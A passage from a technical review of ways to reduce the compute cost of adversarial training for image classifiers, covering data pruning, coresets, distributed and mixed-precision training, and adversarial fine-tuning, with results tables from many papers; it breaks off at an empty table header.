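Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, removed part of the training set once, at the third epoch, and continued training with random-start FGSM on the remaining images. They chose which images to remove either at random or by loss, dropping equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss images. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over 30 runs, and the times include the selection.

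| Images dropped | Chosen by | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.68% | 44.59% | 30.2 |
| 20% | Random | 73.26% | 39.63% | 25.6 |
| 20% | Loss | 70.71% | 37.84% | 26.4 |
| 60% | Random | 64.04% | 33.54% | 16.0 |
| 60% | Loss | 50.64% | 25.32% | 16.6 |

Choosing examples at random worked better than ranking them by loss at both sizes, and even the mildest pruning lowered robust accuracy by 5 points while saving 15% of the training time. On MNIST, dropping 60% of the data by loss gave 70.11% accuracy, compared with 70.05% for the full dataset. Kaufmann and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the results varied by more than 7 points between runs. They left out Wong and colleagues' shortened schedule, which is a much better way to halve the training time.

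Dropping only the easy, low-loss images did the most damage. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Easy Path to Robustness*. Their method, EasyCore, keeps the images with the smallest input gradients, averaged over a training run, and they report up to 5% higher robust accuracy than other selection methods under TRADES. BulletTrain's focus on images near the boundary doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it still trains on the easy images and only attacks them less. Easy images seem worth keeping in the training set even though strong attacks on them add little.

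*Less is More* (2023) reports much better results from pruning, with speedups of up to 3.44 times on CIFAR-10 and 2.02 times on CIFAR-100 at similar or better robust accuracy. If the 3.44-times speedup came only from dropping images, it would mean training on about 29% of them. Kaufmann and colleagues lost 11 points of robust accuracy when they kept 40% of the images and 14 points when they kept 20%, so the result probably depends heavily on the training method and the baseline.

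### Coresets that match the full gradient

A coreset is a small weighted subset that stands in for the whole dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a subset *S* and weights γ whose combined gradient is as close as possible to the gradient over the full training set *V*:

$$\min_{S,\gamma}\ \Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_i+\delta_i,y_i)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x_j+\delta_j,y_j)\Big\|$$

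If the loss is convex in the network's parameters, its distance from the best possible loss provably depends on how well the subset's gradient matches the gradient on the whole attacked training set. Neural networks don't satisfy this convexity assumption, but the result motivates the method. Training starts on all the images. The program then periodically attacks the whole training set, estimates each gradient from the last layer only, and uses a greedy algorithm to choose whole batches and how much weight to give each. Until the next selection, it trains only on those batches, attacking them afresh each time.

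The results for GradMatch, one of the two greedy algorithms tested, show how much the schedule's length matters. The network is a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the attack is PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Schedule | Data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All images | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| Full | Half, by GradMatch | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
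| Half | All images | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| Half | Half, by GradMatch | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

On the full schedule, the coreset halved the training time. But training on every image for half as many epochs was even faster and 6.7 points more robust, probably because it stopped before robust overfitting set in. On the half schedule, the coreset matched the full dataset's robustness in half the time, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. This is the best evidence for the method, although Dolatabadi and colleagues did not train on all the images for a quarter of the full schedule, which would have taken about as long as that coreset run.

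The times include the selection, which seems to use a weaker attack than training does. Reselecting after every epoch instead of every ten added only 59 minutes to the 517-minute run with CRAIG, the other greedy algorithm. A full multi-step attack on every image in every epoch would have taken up most of the time the coreset saved.

Under TRADES, GradMatch also gave a lower robust error than random subsets at every subset size. The method isn't tied to one kind of attack, and it worked on larger images. On ImageNet-100 at 4/255, a ResNet-34 trained on half the data reached 40.72% under PGD-50 in 404 minutes, compared with 40.52% in 855 minutes for one trained on all the data. Its clean accuracy was 1.9 points lower. None of these comparisons used AutoAttack.

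### Cutting the synthetic data

The most robust CIFAR-10 models train mostly on synthetic images, so a selection rule can discard far more images than it could from the original 50,000 photographs. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) starts with a million images generated by a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step.

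To select images, they use a network with standard training, which the pipeline already needs to label the synthetic images. They cluster its second-to-last-layer activations for all the synthetic images with k-means. A small difference between an image's distances to the two nearest cluster centres suggests that the image lies between two classes. They mix these images with images farther from the boundary, since training only on boundary images leads to overfitting. When they kept 20% of the synthetic images, the best mixture had 40% near the boundary.

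A variant briefly fine-tunes the diffusion model with *d*₂ − *d*₁ as an extra loss, so that the model produces more boundary images. It then generates only the 200,000 images it needs, rather than generating more and discarding some.

The table gives results for TRADES on a 28-layer Wide ResNet at a radius of 0.031. The hours are for one A100 GPU and include generation and selection, but not the 55 minutes for the labelling network. The times for random selection and early stopping combine separately reported training and generation times.

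| Synthetic images | Epochs | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49.2% | 10.7 |
| 1 million | 400 | 58.4% | 61.0 |
| 1 million, stopped early | 100 | 55.9% | 18.2 |
| 200,000, random | 100 | 54.2% | 15.0 |
| 200,000, chosen by clustering | 100 | 57.2% | 19.1 |
| 200,000, from the fine-tuned generator | 100 | 57.4% | 15.7 |

Training on images from the fine-tuned generator comes within a point of the full set's robustness in about a quarter of the time. Most of the saving comes from reaching peak robustness in fewer epochs, since Ghosh and colleagues define an epoch as 50,000 images whatever the size of the dataset. Stopping the full-data run at the same epoch saves nearly as much time but leaves the model 1.5 points less robust than training on the generator's images. With 500,000 real photographs from another collection instead of synthetic images, the gap shrinks to 0.2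 points, with 57.6% for the full set stopped early and 57.8% for a fifth of it chosen by clustering.

Selection has a clearer advantage over random choice, at 3.0 points for the synthetic images and 3.6 for the photographs. It also reduces image generation time, which grows quickly with the size of the set. At the 71 images per second that Ghosh and colleagues measured, generating 100 million images would take 16 days on one GPU. They tested at most a million synthetic images, and the share that can be discarded probably changes with scale, since larger models benefit from more data.

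## Hardware and engineering for ImageNet and larger image sets

Selecting data reduces the computation in adversarial training. Using many GPUs or lower-precision numbers finishes the same computation sooner, and a shorter schedule saves time too. These measures also speed up standard training, so most barely change how many times more computation adversarial training needs. On ImageNet, however, the slowest published runs took several days on a large cluster, while a well-engineered run took 12 hours on a single machine.

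### Splitting the work across GPUs

To train on several GPUs, the program gives each one a copy of the network and a share of the minibatch. Each GPU computes a weight gradient from its own images. The GPUs then exchange and average these gradients so every copy of the network makes the same update. The exchange can be slow because the gradient has one number for every weight, which is about 100 megabytes for a ResNet-50.

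Each GPU can run all K steps of the inner attack without communicating with the others, because an image's perturbation depends only on that image and the current weights. A PGD-30 training step does computation equal to 63 forward passes for each gradient exchange, compared with 3 for standard training. This makes adversarial training easier to spread over many machines than standard training, especially when the attack is long.

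Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how well this works in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (2022). They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs at a radius of 2/255, first on one machine with six GPUs and then on six such machines connected by an ordinary one-gigabit network.

| Attack | GPUs | Seconds per epoch | Seconds spent on communication | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | GPU-hours for 30 epochs |
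|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-4 | 6 | 6,022 | not applicable | 62.70% | 37.46% | 301 |
| PGD-4 | 36 | 1,960 | 898 | 63.75% | 36.04% | 588 |
| FGSM, random start | 6 | 1,544 | not applicable | 58.99% | 37.18% | 77 |
| FGSM, random start | 36 | 1,109 | 859 | 58.02% | 36.02% | 333 |

PGD-4 training ran 3.1 times as fast on 36 GPUs as on 6. Without the time spent exchanging gradients, it would have run 5.7 times as fast, close to the ideal of 6. FGSM training ran only 1.4 times as fast, because the GPUs spent 77% of each epoch exchanging gradients. With 36 GPUs, FGSM training finished the 30 epochs in 9 hours instead of 13, but it used more than four times as many GPU-hours.

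A PGD-30 step takes 63 units of computation and a PGD-4 step takes 11, so a PGD-30 epoch on this hardware would need an estimated 6,100 seconds of computation and the same 898 seconds of communication. Communication would then take only 13% of the time.

With the faster network of a high-performance cluster, communication took 15 seconds per epoch instead of about 900, and accuracy hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues also tried sending each gradient value in 8 bits instead of 32, which cut the data by a factor of four but the communication time by only a third. Robust accuracy fell by 0.55 points, which they describe as small, but clean accuracy fell from 63.75% to 56.53%. Compressing the traffic in both directions lowered clean accuracy to 53.09% and made communication slower than with no compression.

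Their convergence theorem also includes a penalty for compression. It bounds the average squared size of the gradient during training, which should approach zero, by a quantity of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{MB}}+\min\Big\{\frac{d}{4^{b}},\frac{\sqrt{d}}{2^{b}}\Big\}+\varepsilon$$

where *T* is the number of weight updates, σ the noise in the gradient, *M* the number of machines, *B* the number of images on each, *d* the number of weights, *b* the number of bits per gradient value and ε the error of the inner attack. More machines reduce the noise term, but longer training does nothing about a weak attack. For a ResNet-50, the compression term is negligible at 32 bits and about 20 at 8 bits, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, which is not true of ordinary networks.

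### Large batches and learning rates

Adding GPUs usually means enlarging the minibatch, since each GPU needs enough images to keep it busy. With 32 images on each of 128 GPUs, the minibatch has 4,096 images, and an ImageNet epoch has only 313 weight updates. If the number of epochs stays the same, the network gets far fewer updates than with small batches, which tends to lower its accuracy.

The usual remedy is a larger learning rate, which is safe because averaging over more images makes the gradient less noisy. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) sets the learning rate to 0.1 for every 256 images in the batch, which gives 1.6 for a batch of 4,096. It raises the rate gradually at the start of training, because such large steps can destabilize a network whose weights are still random.

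Zhang and colleagues went further and gave each layer its own step length. If θᵢ is the list of weights in layer *i*, *u*ᵢ the direction of its update and η the learning rate, the update is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,\min\big(\|\theta_i\|_2,\,10\big)\,\frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|_2}$$

Each layer therefore moves in proportion to the size of its own weights, up to a limit, regardless of its gradient's size. For example, if η is 0.01 and a layer's weight vector has length 5, the layer moves by 0.05. This keeps layers with very large gradients from moving too far and lets layers with tiny gradients still learn.

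With 3,072 images per batch, PGD-4 training without the layer-wise rule gave 57.09% clean accuracy and 30.98% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the rule raised these to 63.75% and 36.04%. The small-batch run was still 1.4 percentage points more robust.

Extra data also helps, because a larger dataset provides more updates per epoch, offsetting some of those lost to larger batches. Zhang and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 additional photographs, using twelve machines with one GPU each. It reached 58.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for a published network of the same kind trained with small batches.

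Some fast learning-rate schedules do not work well at larger scale. Wong and colleagues' single-step method used a cyclic learning rate, but Zhang and colleagues found that schedule too sensitive to the batch size and went back to lowering the rate in a few fixed stages.

Another way to avoid waiting for slow machines is to let each one update the weights whenever it finishes. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried this on ImageNet, but training converged poorly because machines computed some gradients from weights that others had since changed. They switched to synchronized updates over 50 GPUs, with three more as backups.

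### Batch normalization and half precision during the attack

Batch normalization can make attacks require communication between GPUs. If the attack runs the network in training mode, each image's gradient depends on the mean and variance of the other images on the same GPU. Some programs share these statistics between GPUs to make them less noisy. A ResNet-50 has 53 batch-normalization layers, so a PGD-30 training step with shared statistics would need more than 1,600 exchanges during the forward passes alone. Using each GPU's own statistics avoids these exchanges, but the estimates are rough when a GPU has only a few images.

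Running the attack in test mode, with the stored running averages, also needs no exchange. The attack then targets a slightly different network from the one being trained, but this matters little unless the program also reuses the attack's weight gradients, as Mei and colleagues did.

The attack can also use less precise numbers than the final test. Half precision stores each value in 16 bits instead of the usual 32, which halves the memory for activations and speeds up computation on GPUs built for it. The rounding has little effect on pixel values, because half-precision numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, an eighth of an attack step of 1/255. It has little effect on the gradient step either, because a sign step depends only on whether each gradient value is positive or negative.

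Half precision rounds gradients smaller than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in magnitude to zero, so the attack does not change those pixels. During training, a few missed pixels make the attack slightly weaker. During testing, the same rounding can make a network look more robust than it is, like the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein found. Balaji and colleagues therefore ran their training attacks in half precision and their tests in full precision. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass can keep small gradients from becoming zero without changing their signs.

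Mixed precision uses 16-bit numbers except where the computation needs 32 bits, but it reduces training time by less than half. On ImageNet, it cut Wong and colleagues' single-step run from 14.59 hours to 12.14, and Free training from 52.20 hours to 38.76.

### What engineering alone saves on CIFAR-10

Wong and colleagues took their shortcuts from DAWNBench, a competition to train networks as quickly and cheaply as possible. Along with mixed precision, they used a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a peak and then falls back to zero. They set the peak as high as possible without making training diverge. At these high rates, a network can reach its usual accuracy in tens of epochs instead of hundreds.

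| Method | Original run | With the shortcuts | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 4,966 minutes, 205 epochs | 68.8 minutes, 40 epochs | 72 |
| Free-8 | 785 minutes, 205 epochs | 20.9 minutes, 96 epochs | 38 |

These ratios overstate the speedup from engineering. The original networks were Wide ResNets, which need roughly ten times as much arithmetic per image as the ResNet-18 that Wong and colleagues trained. The change of network probably also explains much of the drop in clean accuracy, from 87.30% to 82.46% for PGD-7 and from 85.96% to 78.38% for Free-8. Without that factor of ten, the speedup for PGD training is about 7 times, and running fewer epochs accounts for a factor of about 5.

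For Free training, the remaining factor is between 3 and 4. The 785-minute time was also measured on different hardware. Wong and colleagues measured 674 minutes for the public Free code on their own GPU. They timed the public PGD code on the same GPU, so hardware does not affect the PGD comparison.

Free training gained less from the shortcuts because it needs many short epochs. With them, a Free-8 epoch took 13 seconds and a PGD-7 epoch took 105. But Free training needed 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy and PGD needed 10, so both took about 17.5 minutes.

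### A 12-hour ImageNet run

Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12.14 hours on one machine with four RTX 2080 Ti consumer GPUs. They used FGSM with a random start and increased the image size during training.

| Phase | Epochs | Images resized to | Minutes per epoch | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 160 pixels | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 352 pixels | 53 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 3 | full size | 96 | 4.8 |

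The network learns coarse patterns from small images first, when its weights are changing quickly and fine detail matters less. Small images also take less memory, so the program can use larger batches early in training. Using full-size images for all 15 epochs would have taken about 24 hours, so resizing saved about half the time. The schedule also lowered the learning rate by a factor of ten in each of the later phases. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, did not apply to the batch-normalization layers.

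The same shortcuts did not work as well for Free training. With three replays and the 15-epoch schedule, Free training reached at most 22.25% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 with ten restarts. Doubling the epochs, which gave it as much compute as the FGSM run, raised this to 27.81%, still below the 30.18% of FGSM training. Wong and colleagues warn that they did not tune the shortcuts for Free training, so better settings might close the gap.

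### The cluster runs in GPU-hours

The early ImageNet runs can be compared in GPU-hours, although the GPUs differ in speed. Some of these runs used a perturbation radius of 16/255, four times today's usual radius.

| Run | Network | Training attack | Radius | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-152 | PGD-30 | set per image | 128 V100 | 94 | 12,032 |
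| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-101 | PGD-30 | set per image | 128 V100 | 78 | 9,984 |
| Kannan and colleagues | Inception v3 | PGD | 16/255 | 53 P100 | about 144 | about 7,600 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | PGD-30 | 16/255 | 128 V100 | 52 | 6,656 |
| Balaji and colleagues | ResNet-50 | PGD-30 | set per image | 64 V100 | 92 | 5,888 |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-101 | PGD-30 | 16/255 | 128 V100 | 38 | 4,864 |
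| Wang and Zhang | ResNet-50 | PGD-2 | 16/255 | 8 | about 48 | about 380 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | PGD-4 | 2/255 | 6 | 50 | 301 |
| Wong and colleagues | ResNet-50 | FGSM, random start | 2/255 or 4/255 | 4 RTX 2080 Ti | 12 | 49 |

The three ResNet-50 runs at the bottom of the table used between 1% and 7% of the GPU-hours of the ResNet-50 run by Balaji and colleagues. That run used 120 times as many GPU-hours as the 12-hour run. Each of its training steps needed at least 63 units of computation instead of 5, and it ran for 110 epochs instead of 15. Together these two differences account for a factor of 92.

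Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used their cluster to train networks with extra blocks that smooth out noise in the hidden activations. The blocks are meant to suppress adversarial perturbations, which are tiny in the pixels but grow as they pass through the layers. The times in the table are for the baseline networks, without the blocks. Adding four blocks to the baseline ResNet-152 raised its accuracy under a ten-step targeted attack from 52.5% to 55.7%. The network with the blocks had 42.6% accuracy under a 2,000-step attack.

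Balaji and colleagues used the same setup but gave each image its own radius. The radius grew if an attack at a slightly larger radius failed, and shrank if attacks at both the larger and the current radius succeeded. They reasoned that an image close to another class cannot be robust at a large radius without reducing accuracy elsewhere. On ResNet-50, clean accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, while accuracy under a 1,000-step targeted attack at 16/255 fell from 35.82% to 22.72%.

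After a 30-epoch warm-up, the program chose the radius by running one or two additional ten-step attacks per image before the main 30-step attack. Counted in passes, this increases the compute per training step by up to two-thirds and the compute for the whole run by up to about half. Balaji and colleagues' ResNet-101 run took twice as long as Xie and colleagues' on the same number of V100s, so slower software probably explains part of the difference.

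The training runs that used the most GPU-hours did not always produce much robustness. Kannan and colleagues used PGD training on a mix of clean and attacked images and got only 3.9% accuracy under targeted attacks. They raised this to 27.9% by also penalizing differences between the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. Wong and colleagues later listed this penalty method among the defenses that stronger attacks had defeated.

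In *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, Wang and Zhang (2018) trained networks on a single machine with a two-step attack. Training with a single step of the full radius, 16/255, had failed because the network learned to mislead the attack instead of resisting it. They compared their networks with the ResNet-152 of Xie and colleagues at the same radius.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-100, random wrong label as target | PGD-100, untargeted |
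|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang, ResNet-50 | 58.9% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| Wang and Zhang, ResNet-152 | 63.9% | 26.6% | 7.4% |
| Xie and colleagues, ResNet-152 | 62.3% | 41.7% | 7.3% |

The 30-step network was much better against targeted attacks, the kind it had trained on. Neither network was very robust to untargeted attacks, so at this radius the cluster's extra compute mainly improved robustness to targeted attacks, which are easier to resist. The later runs sought robustness at smaller radii, 2/255 and 4/255, and used untargeted attacks to measure it, so their accuracy figures are not comparable with those of the cluster runs.

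### Filling an under-used GPU

Small networks have the opposite problem from ImageNet networks, since one minibatch does not keep a powerful GPU busy. Attack Rider, the method that Zhan and colleagues propose, uses the idle capacity by attacking several minibatches at once:

1. Measure how many minibatches the GPU can attack in about the same time as one.
2. Load that many minibatches, *b*, and run a single ten-step attack on all of them together.
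3. Shuffle the attacked images and split them back into *b* minibatches of the original size.
4. Update the weights once for each minibatch.

If one attack call takes σ times as long as a weight update, however many minibatches it contains, the speedup is

$$\frac{b\,(\sigma+1)}{\sigma+b}$$

Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four large GPUs allows *b* = 6. If an attack step took as long as a weight update, σ would be 10 and the speedup would be 4.1. The measured time for an attack step was about 0.64 times that of a weight update, so the formula gives a speedup of 3.6. The actual speedup was 3.4, with training time falling from 162 minutes to 47. Accuracy under AutoAttack was almost unchanged, at 46.72% before and 46.77% after.

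The attacks are slightly out of date by the time the network trains on them. With *b* = 6, the last minibatch in each group uses perturbations made five updates earlier. This does little harm, for the same reason that ATTA can reuse perturbations from the previous epoch. Splitting the images back into small minibatches for the weight updates matters much more. When Zhan and colleagues updated the weights once on the whole group instead, training took only 32 minutes, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 42.58%.

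The method also makes data selection worthwhile. BulletTrain alone was slower than PGD training on this hardware, but packing the selected images from about five minibatches into each attack cut its time from 173 minutes to 58 and lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Single-step methods gain less because their attacks already take little time. N-FGSM went from 36 minutes to 24.

None of this helps much at ImageNet scale. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR-10's, the GPUs had room for only two minibatches at once, and PGD training ran just 1.5 times as fast. The image classifiers for which Zhan and colleagues could fit two or more minibatches all took images 32 or 64 pixels wide. They explicitly exclude large vision and language models, which already keep the GPU busy.

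### Two or three attack steps, and web-scale images

Current ImageNet recipes save most of their compute by using very short attacks. Wang and Zhang gave an early reason to expect this to work when they compared the standard seven steps of 2/255 with two steps of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Under PGD-100, the network trained with seven steps had 47.2% accuracy and the one trained with two steps had 46.2%. A two-step attack has a cost multiplier of 2.3, compared with 5.7 for seven steps, so it saved nearly 60% of the compute while losing one point of robust accuracy. Two-step training is also much less prone to catastrophic overfitting than one-step training, and Jia and colleagues saw none in 110 epochs.

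In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein trained modern architectures with a two-step attack at 4/255. They replaced the first layer, which cuts the image into coarse patches, with a short stack of convolutions. Their largest ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design choices from transformers, reached 77.0% clean accuracy and 57.7% under AutoAttack. The 12-hour ResNet-50 reached 55.45% and 30.18% at the same radius, but the ConvNeXt is much larger and needed much more compute.

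Wang, Li and colleagues extended short attacks to web-scale data in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). They trained ViT-g, a vision transformer with about a billion weights, on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned images from the web. Training had two stages:

1. A long pre-training stage on images of 112 pixels, with a one-step attack.
2. A shorter fine-tuning stage on images of 224 pixels, with a three-step attack.

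A transformer splits an image into patches and does roughly the same amount of work for each, so a 112-pixel image needs about a quarter of the computation of a 224-pixel one. If one unit is a forward pass on a full-size image, a training step takes 5/4 = 1.25 units per image in the first stage and 9 in the second. Training on about seven images in the first stage therefore takes as much compute as training on one in the second. Standard training at 224 pixels takes 3 units per image, more than twice as much as the adversarial pre-training.

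That comparison understates the extra computation adversarial training needs, because standard training could use small images too. At the same image size, the multiplier is still 1.7 in the first stage and 3 in the second. Small images reduce the total enough to make adversarial training feasible for a network and dataset of this size.

The resulting ViT-g reached about 71% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It also set records against perturbations measured by other norms, which its training did not include. These results show that training can start with weak attacks on small images, provided that a stage with stronger attacks on full-size images follows. They do not show that a one-step attack is as good as a longer one, because the gain comes from a larger network, more data and the training schedule together.

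## Adversarial fine-tuning of an existing model

In adversarial fine-tuning, a developer takes a network that has had only standard training and trains it on attacked images for a few epochs, instead of adversarially training a new network from random weights. The web-scale run ended in a similar way, with a short stage of stronger attacks on a network that could already classify images.

Adversarial fine-tuning saves compute by taking fewer training steps. Each step takes as much compute as in adversarial training from scratch because the inner attack is the same. A PGD-10 epoch takes 7.7 times as much compute as a standard epoch, so ten epochs of fine-tuning are equivalent to about 77 standard epochs, while 200 epochs from scratch are equivalent to about 1,530. This 20-fold saving assumes that the standard model already exists. If the developer has to train it first, for 200 standard epochs,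 the total is about 277 and the saving is 5.5-fold.

### Ten epochs after standard training

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) fine-tuned networks for ten epochs with a learning-rate schedule they call "slow start, fast decay". The rate starts low, rises smoothly over the first few epochs and then drops quickly. The low start lets the network adapt to attacked images without forgetting what it learned from clean ones. The quick drop limits robust overfitting. In tests on a ResNet-18, keeping the rate constant for longer between cuts raised robust accuracy on training images but lowered it on test images.

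The radius is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning, standard training on 500,000 extra images | 88.42% | 52.8% | 486 minutes |
| ImageNet | PGD from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
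| ImageNet | Single-step from scratch | 61.0% | 43.5% | 12 hours |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuning, standard training on about a billion extra images | 74.5% | 50.5% | 32 hours |

The 486 minutes seem to exclude the standard training, which took about 750 minutes for a network of this size. Including it reduces the speedup on CIFAR-10 from 11-fold to about 4-fold. Each fine-tuning epoch took about 13 times as long as a standard epoch, so either the attack had more than ten steps or the code was slow.

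Fine-tuning's lead in robustness on CIFAR-10 probably comes mostly from its short schedule. The PGD network trained for about 200 epochs, long enough to overfit badly, while Wong and colleagues' 40-epoch PGD-7 run reached 50.69% robust accuracy with a much smaller network. On ImageNet, fine-tuning was 2 points less robust than PGD training from scratch and slightly less robust than the 12-hour single-step run. Its clean accuracy was 8.5 points higher than the single-step network's. Jeddi and colleagues tested only with PGD, not AutoAttack.

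Later work supports their finding that a better starting model gives a better robust model, but ten epochs are often too few. Their networks had already learned to classify the dataset and only had to become robust. A network that must also learn a new task needs much longer training.

### Standard and robust starting points

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with five epochs of adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and 33.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 45.8% and 24.3% for adversarial training from scratch. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same. Adversarially training only the last layer of the pre-trained network gave 46.6% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, slightly more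 than training the whole network from scratch. Pre-training with no attack, or with targeted attacks, did not give substantial robustness.

Training the robust model also takes compute. ImageNet has 26 times as many images as CIFAR-10, so four epochs of ten-step adversarial training on the shrunken ImageNet take about as much compute as 100 epochs from scratch on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning for five epochs therefore saves compute only if someone else has already trained the robust model or if it is reused for many tasks. Few robust pretrained models exist, and Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all the widely used models in public repositories are not robust.

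Whether a robust starting model is the best choice depends on how much fine-tuning is done. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained models, five of them robust, on six small datasets. It trains each with two losses and three protocols, always using a ten-step attack, and measures accuracy on clean images, under common image corruptions and under attacks in three norms. When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the last layer, robust starting models took the top three places. With 50 epochs on all the weights, the best robust starting model came ninth, and first place went to a ConvNeXt with standard pretraining on a large version of ImageNet.

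The long protocol was also more accurate overall. Its best result averaged 66% over all the datasets and tests, compared with 41% for five epochs and 43% for training the last layer. But 50 epochs take ten times as much compute as five, so starting from a standard model avoids the compute needed for robust pre-training but requires more for every new task.

Ngnawé and colleagues show why a standard model needs so long. They fine-tuned six standard models on five datasets with a seven-step attack. Without the attack, accuracy rose from the first epoch. With the attack at a fixed radius of 4/255, one of the networks learned almost nothing until about epoch 10 on Caltech, which contains varied everyday objects, epoch 25 on car models, and past epoch 30 on aircraft variants, which look very similar to one another. The attack damages the features that a standard model relies on before the network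 has learned to use them for the new task. A robust model's features already withstand small perturbations, so it can start learning the task immediately.

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, changes the radius over the 50 epochs:

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<12\\ \epsilon\,\dfrac{t-12}{25} & 12\le t<37\\ \epsilon & t\ge 37\end{cases}$$

The network learns the task first and becomes robust gradually. The table gives results for a ConvNeXt at 4/255, under a ten-step attack that adjusts its own step size.

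| Starting model | Radius | Aircraft, clean | Aircraft, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked | Caltech, clean | Caltech, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Fixed | 7.6% | 4.5% | 69.6% | 43.2% | 83.3% | 61.5% |
| Standard | Scheduled | 78.4% | 38.0% | 88.9% | 57.7% | 89.4% | 61.5% |
| Robust | Fixed | 78.3% | 62.0% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 85.2% | 67.1% |
| Robust | Scheduled | 80.2% | 49.7% | 88.4% | 63.9% | 87.9% | 66.9% |

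The schedule closes the gap in clean accuracy but not in robustness. On aircraft, the standard model is 24 points less robust than the robust one trained at a fixed radius. This seems to conflict with *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, where a standard ConvNeXt won, but that benchmark tuned the learning rates separately for every combination of model and loss. The winner also used TRADES, and the ranking counts clean accuracy and resistance to corruptions as well as adversarial robustness.

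Epsilon-Scheduling also saves some compute if the program skips the attack while the radius is zero. Fifty epochs with seven attack steps take as much compute as 283 standard epochs, and the schedule cuts this to about 227. The radius has to rise gradually. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched straight from clean images to the full radius, accuracy fell back to its initial level and did not recover unless the switch came very early. Jeddi and colleagues tried to avoid this forgetting with a low initial learning rate.

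### Training only some of the weights

Large models often don't fit on one GPU during training, so developers freeze most of the weights. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which some defences for language models also use. It keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and trains two narrow matrices *B* and *A*, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 32, this reduces the trainable weights from about 590,000 to 49,000.

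Freezing weights saves very little of the compute in adversarial training. A PGD-10 training step takes as much compute as 23 forward passes, and the attack accounts for 20 of these because it has to run through the whole network even when weights are frozen. Training only the last layer removes almost all of the final backward pass, which reduces the total to 21. If the trainable weights are spread over all the layers, the final backward pass still has to reach the first layer, so the total is at least 22.

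Freezing weights saves memory because the program has to keep gradients only for the trainable weights, along with the one or two running averages that most optimizers store for each of them. The activations take the same space as before unless the frozen layers let the program discard some of them.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) proposes SAFT, which trains a small part of the original weights and adds no matrices. SAFT first runs one epoch of adversarial training and adds up the size of each weight's gradient. It then trains only the 5% of weights in the attention and feed-forward layers with the largest totals, and freezes the rest. The paper compares SAFT with LoRA on ViT-B, a vision transformer with 85 million weights, pretrained on ImageNet with standard training. The table gives results after 40 epochs of fine-tuning on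 CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Method | Trainable weights | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
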